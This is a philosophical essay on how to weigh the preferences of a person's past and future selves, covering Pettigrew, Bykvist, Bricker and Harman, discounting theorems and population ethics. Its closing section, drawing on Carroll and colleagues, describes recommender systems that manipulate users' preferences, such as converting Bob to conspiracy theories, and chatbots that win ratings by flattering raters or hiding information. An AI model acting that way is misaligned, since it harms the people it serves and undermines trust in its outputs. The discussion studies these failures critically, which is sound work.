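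Pettigrew thinks Fernando is right to bind himself, and that similarity of values explains why better than distance in time does. Suppose the retired Fernando will care much more about the money and assign 46 to keeping it. If the later self's weight depended only on shared memories and experiences, it would stay the same, and giving would win only if α were below 3/47. Pettigrew finds it implausible that Fernando should yield to his later self just because that self will hold a more extreme view. If the weight depends on similarity, it falls as the later view becomes more extreme, and Pettigrew says the lower weight balances the more extreme view.

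Lowering a self's weight offsets a wider gap in his ratings only if the weight falls fast enough as the gap grows. Let *g* be the gap between the retired Fernando's two ratings, and let *r* be his weight compared with a total of 1 for the other selves. Their 3-point preference for giving wins if *rg* is below 3. If *r* is 1/*g*, the retired self never wins, because *rg* is always 1. But if *r* is 1/√*g*, he wins once *g* is more than 9. Pettigrew doesn't specify how quickly the weight should fall, so his proposal doesn't yet guarantee the result he wants.

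Weighting selves by similarity also fits badly with the reason for counting them, which was that a later self has a claim on the decision even if the present self doesn't share its values. The rule gives that claim the least weight when their values differ most, as in the disputes that made aggregation seem necessary. We can favour our friends when we give presents, but a trustee who gave less weight to beneficiaries who disagreed with him would be abusing his position. Fernando seems more like a trustee than someone giving presents when he makes a binding decision about his retirement.

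The nobleman's case may not support the rule either. We can think his wife should keep her promise without thinking that the young man's values deserve more weight than the older man's. Following the rule would also lead the two men to opposite conclusions, since the young man would give little weight to the landowner he will become, and the landowner would later give little weight to the young man.

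### Trading into a loss

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that discounting later selves by their connection to your present self can make you accept trades that are certain to leave you worse off. Some connections, such as your memory of scratching your nose, fade within minutes, while character traits and important memories last for years. You will therefore have many fewer connections to your present self in an hour than in a minute, but almost as many in a year and an hour as in a year and a minute. If your concern for later selves follows these connections, it falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Strotz showed that this kind of discounting leads to preference reversals if it follows the same pattern from every date.

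Pettigrew illustrates the danger with theatre tickets. A friend offers you a spare ticket to *In the Heights* for free or one to *Hamilton* for a small price. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay for that ticket. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, so you pay a little more to switch to the ticket you could have had for free.

Pettigrew recognises that his own rule has the same problem if the weights shift. Suppose Aneri always gives her present self the most weight. At the start of her police training, she would pay for a posting with some independence. A few years later, when she has come to value conformity, she would pay to exchange it for a more closely supervised posting that she could have had at the start.

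Ahmed holds that a rational person's discounting must follow the same pattern from every date. Pettigrew disagrees, because the day someone's child is born will probably connect her to the next day's self more strongly than an ordinary day would. He accepts that discounting may follow the same pattern for someone whose days are all alike, and that she would then be open to a sure loss, but he denies that this makes her irrational.

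He says it is irrational to choose an option that is certain to leave you worse off than another. But having preferences that would lead you to do so if you received a particular pair of offers isn't itself such a choice, and you may never receive those offers. No other preferences would serve you better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved your money. But if your friend had let you choose only in the morning, you would have picked the show your actual morning self liked less.

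Inconsistent beliefs are harder to defend in this way. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that Andi is under five feet tall, but only 40 per cent sure that Andi is under six feet, will accept a pair of bets that must lose her money. Pettigrew cites mathematical results showing that some consistent set of beliefs would serve her better on average, over all the bets she might face, whatever Andi's height. This calculation needs a fixed measure of how good each result is for her. When her preferences change, we have no such measure, and using either her morning or her afternoon preferences would favour one self over the other.

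Pettigrew's reply seems right about what exploitability proves, but it won't help someone who actually faces such offers, perhaps from a seller who has learnt her habits. Foresight would protect her money even if her preferences changed. A sophisticated chooser who knew that she would switch in the afternoon wouldn't pay for the *Hamilton* ticket, because she would never use it. She would take the other ticket and keep it, though her morning self still wouldn't get to see *Hamilton*.

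Giving every self the same weight at all times would also prevent these losses. Pettigrew objects that equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions. You may share few memories or values with yourself in fifty years, yet that self would count as much as your present one. Critics of utilitarianism make a similar complaint, and its defenders can answer that morality requires us to look beyond our own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer isn't available in a theory of rational choice. But he also argues that Blandine has obligations to her past selves, and if selves can have obligations to one another, that answer is harder to dismiss.

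### When fixed weights produce reversals

In Pettigrew's framework, fixed weights prevent reversals because each self assigns utilities to whole courses of events, and those utilities never change. Fixed weights may not prevent reversals when the parties live through the whole period and revalue the future as it gets closer.

Suppose two people run a household together. One multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for each period of delay, and the other by 0.9. Both discount at a constant rate, so neither would reverse a preference if choosing alone. They average their valuations, with equal weights in every period.

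| Periods of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Patient person | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

By the average, the couple prefer a benefit of 1 now to a benefit of 1.38 one period later, because 1.38 × 0.70 is 0.966. If both benefits are delayed by two periods, they prefer the later one, because 1.38 × 0.427 is 0.589, which is more than 0.53. They therefore plan to wait for the larger benefit, but take the smaller one when the time comes. Together they have a present bias that neither has alone. They can also lose money, because they would pay up to 0.059 at the start to swap the smaller benefit for the larger, and up to 0.034 two periods later to swap back.

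This happens because the impatient person's valuation of distant benefits shrinks faster, so the patient person's valuation makes up a growing share of the total. The average keeps 70 per cent of its value in the first period, 76 per cent in the second and 81 per cent in the third, and this percentage gradually approaches 90. The same figures could describe one person in Ahmed's argument, if half of her connection to later selves consisted of traces that lost half their strength each period, and the other half of traces that lost a tenth.

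Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved a general theorem about this in the mid-2010s. Alcalá (2018) explains in *On the time consistency of collective preferences* that it concerns people with different discount factors who evaluate a shared stream of consumption. If their collective preferences respect unanimity, those preferences must either follow one member, called a dictator, or be time-inconsistent. Rules that respect unanimity without a dictator produce a present bias. The theorem assumes that the members and their weights stay the same.

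Alcalá uses economist Yoram Halevy's distinction between three properties to show how we might avoid this result. Preferences are *stationary* if adding the same delay to two dated benefits never changes which one ranks higher. They are *time-invariant* if they depend only on how far off the benefits are, whatever today's date. They are *time-consistent* if the ranking of two benefits on fixed dates never changes as time passes. Any two of these properties imply the third. The couple's average isn't stationary, so it can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent. The couple apply equal weights afresh in every period, which makes their average time-invariant but not time-consistent.

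### Ways around the theorem

Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal (2018) gave up time invariance instead. They considered a planner who acts for people with different discount factors and changes each person's weight according to the date. Alcalá derives such a rule, in which we multiply each person's weight by their discount factor every period and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The couple's weights start at 0.5 each, and become 0.36 and 0.64 after one period and 0.24 and 0.76 after two. The combined discount factor for the next period is then 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.76 × 0.9, or about 0.81. A benefit of 1.38 one period later is now worth 1.11, so the couple wait for it as they planned.

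The plan is stable because the patient person gradually takes control. After ten periods, the impatient person's weight is about 0.3 per cent. Critch's rule similarly moved weight towards whoever made better predictions. In Alcalá's model, the members live forever and pool their savings but consume separate shares, so an impatient member can have more early on in return for less later. The couple, however, share a benefit that they can't divide. The impatient person will have had more influence over early decisions, but will care as much as ever about what happens in period ten.

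Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke (2018) changed the unanimity condition so that a policy must follow a preference shared by one generation only if future generations share it too. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) report in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that a planner can then discount at a constant rate without following any one member, if the planner is more patient than everyone in the group. The couple would both rather have 1 now than 1.05 next period, since even the patient person values the delayed benefit at only 0.945. A planner with a discount factor of 0.96 values it at 1.008 and waits. This overrides everyone alive today, but the condition allows it because people born next period would rather have the 1.05. In effect, Feng and Ke apply the multi-self Pareto criterion to generations that ignore the past.

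Mu and colleagues' own theorem is about a group choosing when to receive a prize, such as a company comparing projects with uncertain completion dates. Its members agree on how much each prize is worth and differ only in impatience. If the group's preferences respect unanimity, are stationary and maximise expected discounted utility, they must match those of one member. The result depends on the dates being uncertain. For single prizes on known dates, the group could use any constant discount rate between those of its members, so the couple could avoid their reversal by using a discount factor of 0.8.

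Mu and colleagues avoid a dictator when dates are uncertain by averaging delays instead of utilities. Suppose a prize will arrive either now or in two periods, with equal probability. The impatient person considers this as good as a certain delay of 0.68 periods, and the patient person 0.95. With equal weights, the group treats it as a certain delay of 0.81. Putting off every option by two periods adds 2 to each of these figures, so it can't reverse the group's ranking. But the group must give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which Harsanyi's theorem depends on. Under that axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.

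The discount rates may also come from advisers who have no personal stake in the decision. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, consider a government whose experts disagree about the right rate. In a survey published in 2001, economists recommended an average of 3.96 per cent for long-term projects, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. Dong-Xuan and Bich propose valuing each project under every discount factor, adding a penalty that is larger for less credible factors, and using the lowest result. They acknowledge that this method, though more cautious than an average, is still time-inconsistent.

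*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) extends the problem to artificial agents that serve several principals or one person's competing interests. In its example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3, but each day of delay multiplies the value of play by 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Always playing is worth 1 in total, and always working is worth 3. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.2, and playing for two days before starting work is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. If it repeats this calculation every day, it will play forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

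Pitis proves that this can't be avoided in general if the combined preferences depend only on the agent's present situation and what may follow from it. His theorem also requires those preferences to satisfy the axioms of expected utility, be time-consistent, rank two plans equally whenever every principal or interest does, and give each principal or interest some influence. No method of combining preferences meets all these conditions for every set of discount factors, though some do if the factors are equal.

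The solution is to let rewards depend on what has happened before, which is what "non-Markovian" means. From the first day's point of view, play on the second day is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. An agent that still used these values on the second day would start work, as it had planned. Pitis shows that, to stay consistent, the agent needs only one extra parameter for each objective. As in Millner and Heal's solution, the more patient objective gains influence over time. If the principals are successive generations, the later ones may have little say. Pitis therefore also suggests a way of discounting that gives up some consistency to treat generations more fairly.

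Work and play can both matter to the same person every day, so Pitis's model fits her quite well. It fits the nobleman less well, because he holds his two sets of values at different times. His selves also needn't differ in patience, and if both had a discount factor of 0.9, fixed weights for their values would give a stable plan, provided the older man kept using them. But the older man's values give him no reason to keep a weight the young man chose, which is why the young man needed a document that only his wife could revoke.

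## Choices that decide which later selves exist

The young nobleman expects to grow conservative whether or not he signs his document, so he can list his later selves before he decides. Aneri can't list hers in advance, because her choice of job helps determine which later selves she will have.

We can call a self *realised* if it exists in the outcome we are judging, and *reachable* if it would exist under at least one of the available options. The police officer is a reachable self for Aneri now, but will be realised only if Aneri joins the police.

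### Four ways of counting

If Aneri takes the conservation job, her later self will rate both jobs as she does now:

| Self | Exists if she chooses | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | either job | 3 | 5 |
| Later, in the police | police work | 10 | 1 |
| Later, in conservation | conservation work | 3 | 5 |

She could count only the selves that will exist whatever she chooses, which here means her present self. She could average the ratings that the realised selves give to the life they are part of, as Pettigrew does, or add those ratings up. Or she could let every reachable self rate both jobs. With equal weights, the results are:

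| Rule | Police work | Conservation work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only selves that exist either way | 3 | 5 | Conservation |
| Average over realised selves | 6.5 | 5 | Police |
| Sum over realised selves | 13 | 10 | Police |
| Average over all reachable selves | 5.33 | 3.67 | Police |

One reason to count only the selves that exist either way is that if Aneri turns down the police, the officer will never exist to be disappointed. But the rule also ignores how the officer would fare if she did exist, and it ignores later selves in exactly those decisions that would change a person's values. If Aneri were going to value conformity more as she aged, whatever her job, the rule would count her later self, and police work would win by 6.5 to 3. The rule therefore counts her later values only if she can't prevent them, which is odd.

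The rule also depends heavily on what counts as a new self. Any two jobs would leave Aneri with slightly different values. If every small difference in values created a different self, no later self would exist under both options, and her present self would decide everything.

Letting all the reachable selves rate both jobs has another problem, because it counts opinions that nobody will ever hold. In the more realistic version of the story, the officer rates police work at only 5.5. Conservation then scores higher when we average over realised selves, by 5 to 4.25. Police work still scores higher when we average over all reachable selves, by 3.83 to 3.67, but only because the officer would dislike conservation work, and the officer would never exist if Aneri chose conservation.

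Bricker considers such a rule and rejects it. For every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and he sees no reason to care what such people would think of his life. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, adds that an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose Aneri could also become a tax inspector, a job that all her reachable selves would rate at 1. As an inspector, she would rate police work at 2 and conservation work at 8. With four reachable selves, conservation beats police work by 4.75 to 4.5, so adding a job she would never accept has reversed her choice between the other two.

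In another of Bykvist's examples, you would rate both lives at −20 if you lived the first and at 20 if you lived the second. Adding up all the reachable ratings gives each life a total of zero, so this rule ranks a life you would hate equally with one you would love.

### Lives of different lengths

Summing and averaging over the realised selves rank Aneri's options the same way because each option contains two selves. Pettigrew assumes that every course of events contains the same number of selves, and lists this among the simplifications that a complete theory would have to drop. If we count one self per decade, the assumption fails whenever a choice affects how long someone lives.

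Suppose police work would shorten Aneri's life to three more decades. She would rate her life at 3 in the first decade, while she kept her present values, and at 10 in each of the next two, as a contented officer, for a total of 23 and an average of 7.67. In conservation she would live for five decades and rate her life at 5 in each, for a total of 25 and an average of 5. Averaging favours police work, and summing favours conservation.

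Bricker rejects summing because in one case it overrides the preference of every self. A man with incurable cancer can live through a final year of mental and physical deterioration or end his life before it. He has always thought that such a year would have no value. At every age he rates the longer life, of 51 years, at 100, and the shorter one, of 50 years, at 101. With one self per year, the longer life has the higher total, 5,100 to 5,050, although every self prefers the shorter one. Each self rates the *whole* life, so the extra self in the longer life counts the fifty good years again. Averaging gives the shorter life 101 and the longer one 100, which correctly matches what every self prefers.

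But averaging can also override every self's preference. Suppose a woman of fifty could live for another ten years. At every age so far, she has rated the longer life at 80 and the shorter one at 79. In those last ten years she would be harder to please, and would rate the longer life at 70 and the shorter one at 60. Counting one self per year, all sixty selves prefer the longer life, but averaging favours the shorter one, because the longer life averages 78.3 across sixty selves and the shorter one averages 79 across fifty. Bricker's case is a good reason to reject summing, but it doesn't establish that averaging is right.

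Summing also has the disadvantage of needing a meaningful zero. If we subtract 2 from all of Aneri's ratings, the average still favours police work, but the totals, which had favoured conservation, become 17 for police work and 15 for conservation. So besides giving the selves a common zero, as Pettigrew's method does, we would have to know which rating makes an extra decade neither good nor bad.

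### The comparison with population ethics

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people exist. One of its main puzzles is the *non-identity problem*, which Parfit made famous. In one of his cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now instead of waiting, and so gives her child a bad start in life. We want to say she should have waited for the child's sake. But if she had waited, she would have had a different child, and this one would never have existed. As long as the child's life is worth living, it is hard to say her decision made the child worse off.

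The problem is most serious for *person-affecting* views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A strict version counts only people who will exist whatever we do, much as Aneri might count only her present self. The *total* view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the *average* view by welfare per person.

Suppose Aneri could spend all her savings on a year of travel that would also change her values. She now rates travelling at 6 and staying at 5. If she travelled, her penniless later self would rate her life at 1, but if she stayed, her later self would rate it at 9. If we count only the selves that exist either way, she should travel. Like the girl's child, the penniless self would not have existed if Aneri had chosen differently.

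The comparison is imperfect, because the penniless self can make a complaint that the child can't. On any ordinary view of identity, both later selves are Aneri, so she can say that *she* would have been better off if she had stayed. Bricker similarly treats the unity of a person over time as basic to prudence. But to say how much better off she would have been, we have to decide whose rating of the settled life to use. The traveller might rate it at 2, while the self who lived it would have rated it at 9.

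The comparison with population ethics also fails because selves rate whole lives. Each person in a population has her own welfare, so adding a person doesn't count anyone else's welfare again, whereas adding a year to the life of the man with cancer did cause repeated counting. A person who never exists is also usually thought to have no level of welfare, but we can say what the police officer would think of conservation work even if that officer never exists. Population ethics therefore offers no close parallel to letting every reachable self rate every option.

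One objection to the average view is weaker when the view is applied to a single life. Parfit pointed out that, on this view, whether a couple should have a child may depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their welfare affects the average. That seems absurd. It is less absurd that a woman's first fifty years should affect how we judge her whole life, although it is still strange if they make it a mistake for her to live ten more years that every self wants.

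### When each choice makes the other look better

Aneri will be content with whichever job she takes. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) considers the opposite problem. You are thinking of getting married, and you know you will prefer to be single if you marry and to be married if you stay single. Bykvist's 2007 paper explains that marriage would give you perfectionist standards that your own marriage would not meet, while you would be less demanding if you stayed single. The following numbers, from the 2007 paper, fit the case. A negative number means you dislike the life, and zero means you are indifferent to it.

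| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | −2 | 0 |
| If you stay single | 8 | 6 |

Resolving never to do anything you will regret doesn't help, because you will regret either choice. To follow the preferences you will actually have, you would need to know what you were going to do before you could work out what you should do. Adding up both ratings of each life gives a tie, with 6 for marriage and 6 for staying single. You also can't consult only the self who exists either way, because Bykvist assumes for simplicity that you hold the same attitudes throughout each possible life.

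He solves this by giving each possible self a say only about the life it leads. If you married, you would dislike your life (−2), and if you stayed single, you would like it (6), so you should stay single. You will wish you had married, but how you feel about a life you don't lead is irrelevant to how good that life would be for you.

Suppose we change two of the numbers, so that if you married, you would rate married life at 0 and single life at −2. You would then prefer married life whether or not you married. Surprisingly, under Bykvist's rule you should still stay single, because you would be indifferent to your life if you married and would like it if you didn't.

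Bykvist accepts this. He sees a contradiction between two principles that each look plausible. One says that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while leading it. The other, which he calls Dominance, says that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. He gives up Dominance, which extends the idea behind the Pareto criterion to selves that can't both exist.

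Dominance can also produce a cycle. Suppose you could become a doctor, a farmer or a pilot:

| If you became | Your ranking would be |
|---|---|
| A doctor | pilot, doctor, farmer |
| A farmer | doctor, farmer, pilot |
| A pilot | farmer, pilot, doctor |

You might prefer being a doctor to being a farmer whichever of the two you became. By the same test, being a farmer might be better than being a pilot, and being a pilot better than being a doctor. Each self has a consistent ranking, but Dominance ranks the three careers in a cycle, so it doesn't identify a best one.

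Pettigrew also rejects Dominance, using an example about taste. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less. You can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by ice cream. You would prefer ice cream after either pill, but you should obviously take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet.

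The example is less decisive than it looks. Someone who has taken the first pill wishes she could have ice cream *with her present tastes*, not that she had taken the second pill and eaten ice cream she hated. If we describe the menus fully, she is glad she chose the first one, so her possible selves don't unanimously prefer the other menu.

Bykvist notes that many conflicts about marriage disappear in the same way, because people often want to be married only if they will still want it once they are. But ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Suppose you would regard marriage as sacred whichever life you led, and would therefore rank married life higher, but would feel more warmly about your life if you were single. Under Bykvist's rule, you should stay single despite that ideal. This case is a harder test for the rule than the pills, and someone who thinks ideals should override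 feelings may prefer to keep Dominance.

### Whether regret makes a life worse

In his comments on Bykvist's work, McKerlie agreed that you should create the self who will be better off, but he thought that regret might affect how well off a self is. For example, he suggested that someone who is satisfied with her career may still have a worse life because she deeply regrets never writing a book expressing her best ideas.

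Bykvist replies that subtracting something for regret would count it twice, because the ratings already measure how someone feels about her whole life, including any regret. He also shows that a separate penalty can give strange results. Suppose you rate your life at 20 but would rate a blissful life at 100. Subtracting the difference of 80 gives a life you love a score of −60, even if nobody could ever have led the blissful one.

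This answers the suggestion about felt regret, but McKerlie also suggested that an unfulfilled preference for another life might be bad for you even if it causes no unpleasant feelings. Bykvist answers that missing something good is not itself bad. That seems right about the blissful life nobody could have led, but less clear about the writer who longs for posthumous fame. If his work disappears after his death, he will never feel the loss, yet many people who think that satisfying desires makes a life better would say his life went worse.

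Cheragh, one of Pettigrew's characters, has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and the novel won't meet them, so she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

Pettigrew thinks such cases pose no special problem, because his rule leaves out how a self rates a life it doesn't lead. Suppose Cheragh now rates writing the novel at 7 and not writing it at 4. After writing it, she would rate having done so at 3 and not having done so at 5. With equal weights, writing is worth (7 + 3)/2 = 5, and not writing is worth 4. So she should write the novel, even though she will wish she hadn't. If she would later rate having written it below 1, she shouldn't write it.

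That calculation treats her two standards as different values with equal authority. But someone who learns to write well may also learn to recognise good writing. If so, her later opinion is evidence that the novel would be worse than she now thinks, and she should lower her present rating too. She might still have a good reason to write it, because doing so would make her a better judge of novels.

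### Changing the preferences to fit the life

Unlike Bykvist's simplified model, Bricker's account allows preferences to change within each possible life as well as between them. It first averages the ratings given by the selves in one course of events. We can write U_w(x) for the average rating that the selves in course *w* give to course *x*. Bricker then distinguishes two ways of saying that someone has satisfied her preferences as well as possible:

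- U_w(w) is at least as high as U_w(x) for every available course *x*.
- U_w(w) is at least as high as U_x(x) for every available course *x*.

The first test uses only the preferences Aneri ends up with. If she joins the police, her two selves give police work an average of 6.5 and conservation an average of 3. If she takes the conservation job, the averages are 3 for police work and 5 for conservation. Each choice passes the test if she makes it, so the test can't help her decide. The second test, averaging over realised selves, compares 6.5 with 5 and favours police work. Bricker accepts this second test.

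His argument against using only the final preferences involves a pill that would make a man the willing slave of a wicked master. The man's life would be miserable, but the pill would also make him prefer whatever actually happened to any alternative, so he would rate his life below zero and every alternative lower still. By the first test, he would have lived as prudently as possible, but by the second, taking the pill is a terrible mistake, because if he had refused it he would have had a life that he rated above zero.

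The second test is more convincing when the change is less drastic. In another of Bricker's cases, a philosopher can teach in rural Wyoming or stay in New York and drive a taxi. He dislikes the country, and would go on disliking it if he stayed in New York. But if he moved, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and would be far happier with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks he should move.

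The same reasoning seems to recommend taking a *complacency pill*, which makes a person completely satisfied with any circumstances. Bricker finds this hard to accept. He answers that a sharp enough break in someone's preferences is like death, so the contented person would not be the one who took the pill. Taking the pill would then resemble suicide, which the second test recommends only if every other future is bleak enough. Bricker also suspects that identity is a matter of degree, and says that a full theory would have to account for those degrees.

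This answer depends heavily on how large a change someone can survive. The pill might leave its user's memories and character intact and change only how satisfied she is. Bricker could say that this is still too sharp a break for her to survive, but moving to Wyoming also reverses many of the philosopher's preferences. The difference may lie in how the preferences change, as Korsgaard's view suggests. The philosopher would come to like rodeos by going to them, whereas the pill would make its user satisfied with anything, including a life that gave her no reason for satisfaction.

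Pettigrew has a related worry about people who adapt to their circumstances too easily. He thinks it would be monstrous to come to value the oppression in your society because that is easier than reducing it. Even when the circumstances are harmless, we may accuse someone who adapts this way of selling out. Weighting selves by similarity of values would make the complacency pill harder to justify, and he also considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. But weighting by similarity would also make moving to Wyoming harder to justify, unless the philosopher had some further reason to treat the two changes differently.

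### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes wondering whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked on the paper, and concluded that she should work on it. This looks like good reasoning, but the fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way. If she has a child now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait.

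In a similar case from Pettigrew, Deborah has decided to have a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. A child conceived three months later would face no such risk, and she would much rather have the healthy child. But if she conceives now, she will love the child she has and prefer that child to any other. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but this is plainly a bad reason for not waiting.

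Deborah will be glad whichever she does, so the argument supports both options, but Harman argues that this doesn't fully explain why it fails. When we expect to be glad either way, we often conclude that either choice would be reasonable, but it would not be reasonable for the girl to have a child at fourteen.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is more plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change in the meantime. But what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love. A mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists, even if things would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there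 is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason for the preference.

This explains how someone can reasonably be glad of a choice she should not have made. Harman applies it to a dispute about whether parents should give deaf babies cochlear implants. Some deaf adults are glad that nobody cured their deafness, and conclude that nobody should cure it in others. Harman thinks their gladness is reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are, but that it gives no reason to withhold an implant from a baby whom deafness hasn't yet shaped. She also holds that deafness makes a life worse overall, which many deaf people dispute, but her objection to the inference doesn't depend on that claim.

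Pettigrew explains Deborah's mistake differently. He supposes that she will eventually rate having her child equally highly whichever child she has, so her present preference for the healthy child breaks the tie. If she now rates conceiving immediately at 2 and waiting at 8, and will later rate whichever she chose at 9, the averages are 5.5 and 8.5, so she should wait.

This explanation depends on the later ratings being equal or nearly equal. If caring for the child with the poor prognosis bonded Deborah to that child so strongly that she rated having the child at 16, the average for conceiving now would be 9, and under Pettigrew's rule she should not wait. He could give that later self less weight, but Harman's explanation doesn't need this adjustment. Deborah's selves are also not the only parties to her decision. Even if all of them would be delighted with the first child, we might still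 think she should wait, because a child conceived now would be likely to develop an aggressive cancer. The original non-identity problem is how to justify that thought.

Harman warns against simply choosing what you would be *more* glad to have done. Mary has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make her and the other four considerably worse off. If she had no more children, she would be mildly glad that she was sensible, but if she had a fifth, she would be intensely glad, because she wouldn't be able to bear the thought of that child not existing.

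This example need not refute Bykvist's rule too, because how glad Mary is about her choice is different from how highly she rates her life. Suppose that with four children she would rate her life at 8 and a life with five at 7. With five children, she would rate her life at 6 and a life with four at 1. Her gladness is the gap between the two ratings, which is 1 with four children and 5 with five. Under Bykvist's rule, she should compare 8 with 6 and not have another child. In Harman's view, the rule would give the wrong answer only if love for the fifth child also raised Mary's rating of her whole life above 8.

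"I'll be glad I did it" reasoning can be good when a choice won't affect your later values, as is usually the case when you decide whether to work or see a film. The same later self will then judge both outcomes, and the outcome she prefers is also the one she would rate more highly while living it. Her gladness can therefore be good evidence about which option is better for her, although your present preferences may still count against that option. Pettigrew goes too far in concluding that such reasoning is always deeply mistaken, on the grounds that it relies on a later self comparing the life she leads with one she doesn't. Harman thinks the reasoning is often good, unless you have reason to think that the gladness will come from misleading evidence, a new attachment or an inability to identify with the person you would otherwise have become.

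Her last exception applies to Aneri. If Aneri joins the police, she will be glad she did, but only because police work will have changed what she values. Harman gives the similar example of someone who joins the army reserves and comes to value the toughness and respect for authority that they instil. Harman holds that this later approval is not evidence that joining was the better choice. Pettigrew can agree, because his case for police work rests on how highly Aneri would rate her life as an officer, not on her belief that she chose correctly.

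A stronger form of the reasoning requires both that you would be glad if you did something and that you would be sorry if you didn't. Harman leaves open whether that is enough to show that you should do it. She thinks the principle would fail if people could have reasonable aversions that work like love in reverse, making them regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about. The principle closely resembles Dominance, so Bykvist's marriage example with the changed numbers also challenges it, and that example involves no such aversion. In it, you would be glad if you married and sorry if you didn't, yet you would like your life more if you stayed single.

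The difference between gladness and satisfaction also matters when people rely on others' reports, as Pettigrew suggests prospective parents should. Harman's *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they consider how glad they are that their own children exist. Someone deciding whether to adopt should therefore ask parents how well their lives are going, not whether they would do it again.

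## What an agent that shapes preferences does under each rule

A rule that leads to sensible advice for Aneri may be a poor one for training an AI system. Aneri has only a few jobs to choose from, and her choice changes her own later values. An AI system may change the values of the person it serves, and if its developers train it to find whatever actions score highest under the rule, it could discover ways of changing people that nobody had considered.

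Carroll and colleagues model the problem as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in a state *s*, the person is in a preference state θ (theta), and the system takes an action *a*, which can change both. Each preference state has a reward function R_θ, which gives the value that the person in that state places on any step, including steps when they are in a different preference state. For example, the earlier Alice can put a value on the later Alice's dinners. Carroll and colleagues let θ cover beliefs and moods as well as values, because methods that learn preferences from behaviour rarely separate them. The model doesn't determine which reward function should apply to each step, so someone has to choose a rule.

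### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two selves value each step like this:

| Self | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of each step's value to the self who exists when that step begins. Over two steps, doing nothing yields 20 and showing Bob the theories yields −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing yields 30 and showing him the theories yields 100. The system therefore converts Bob whenever it plans for more than two steps, although natural Bob never wants it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time maximise roughly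 this sum, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Other rules give these results over ten steps:

| Rule | Never show | Always show | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self judges every step | 100 | −1,000 | Never |
| Last self judges every step | 100 | 1,000 | Always |
| Each self judges its own step | 100 | 800 | Always |
| Both reachable selves judge every step, with equal weights | −450 | 0 | Always |

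Pettigrew's average over realised selves also comes to 800 for converting Bob, since one natural self rates the whole course at −1,000 and nine converted selves rate it at 1,000. If the last self judges, the system should convert Bob even if it acts only once. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. People rate a reply after they receive it, so a chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering the rater or hiding information.

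Even if natural Bob rated conversion far below −100 because it would really be a disaster, the converted selves' approval could still outweigh his rating, since it grows with the number of steps. He would have to lower his rating whenever the system was going to run for longer. Carroll and colleagues point out that he would then be choosing numbers to win, and that converted Bob could respond by raising his.

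The sum can also be higher with interference that both selves oppose. In another of their examples, the first self values inaction at 5 and interference at 0, and the self that interference creates values them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while interfering nine times and then stopping totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference that both selves share. Bykvist, who gave up Dominance, could answer that the second self likes her life more. But that answer depends on where zero is on her scale. If we subtract 20 from both her numbers, her preferences stay the same, but interfering no longer has the higher sum.

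Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers as in Bob's case for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants the trainer to nudge her even at tired times. Many people who would condemn converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. Yet a rule that uses only the selves' ratings and how actions change them must treat the two cases alike.

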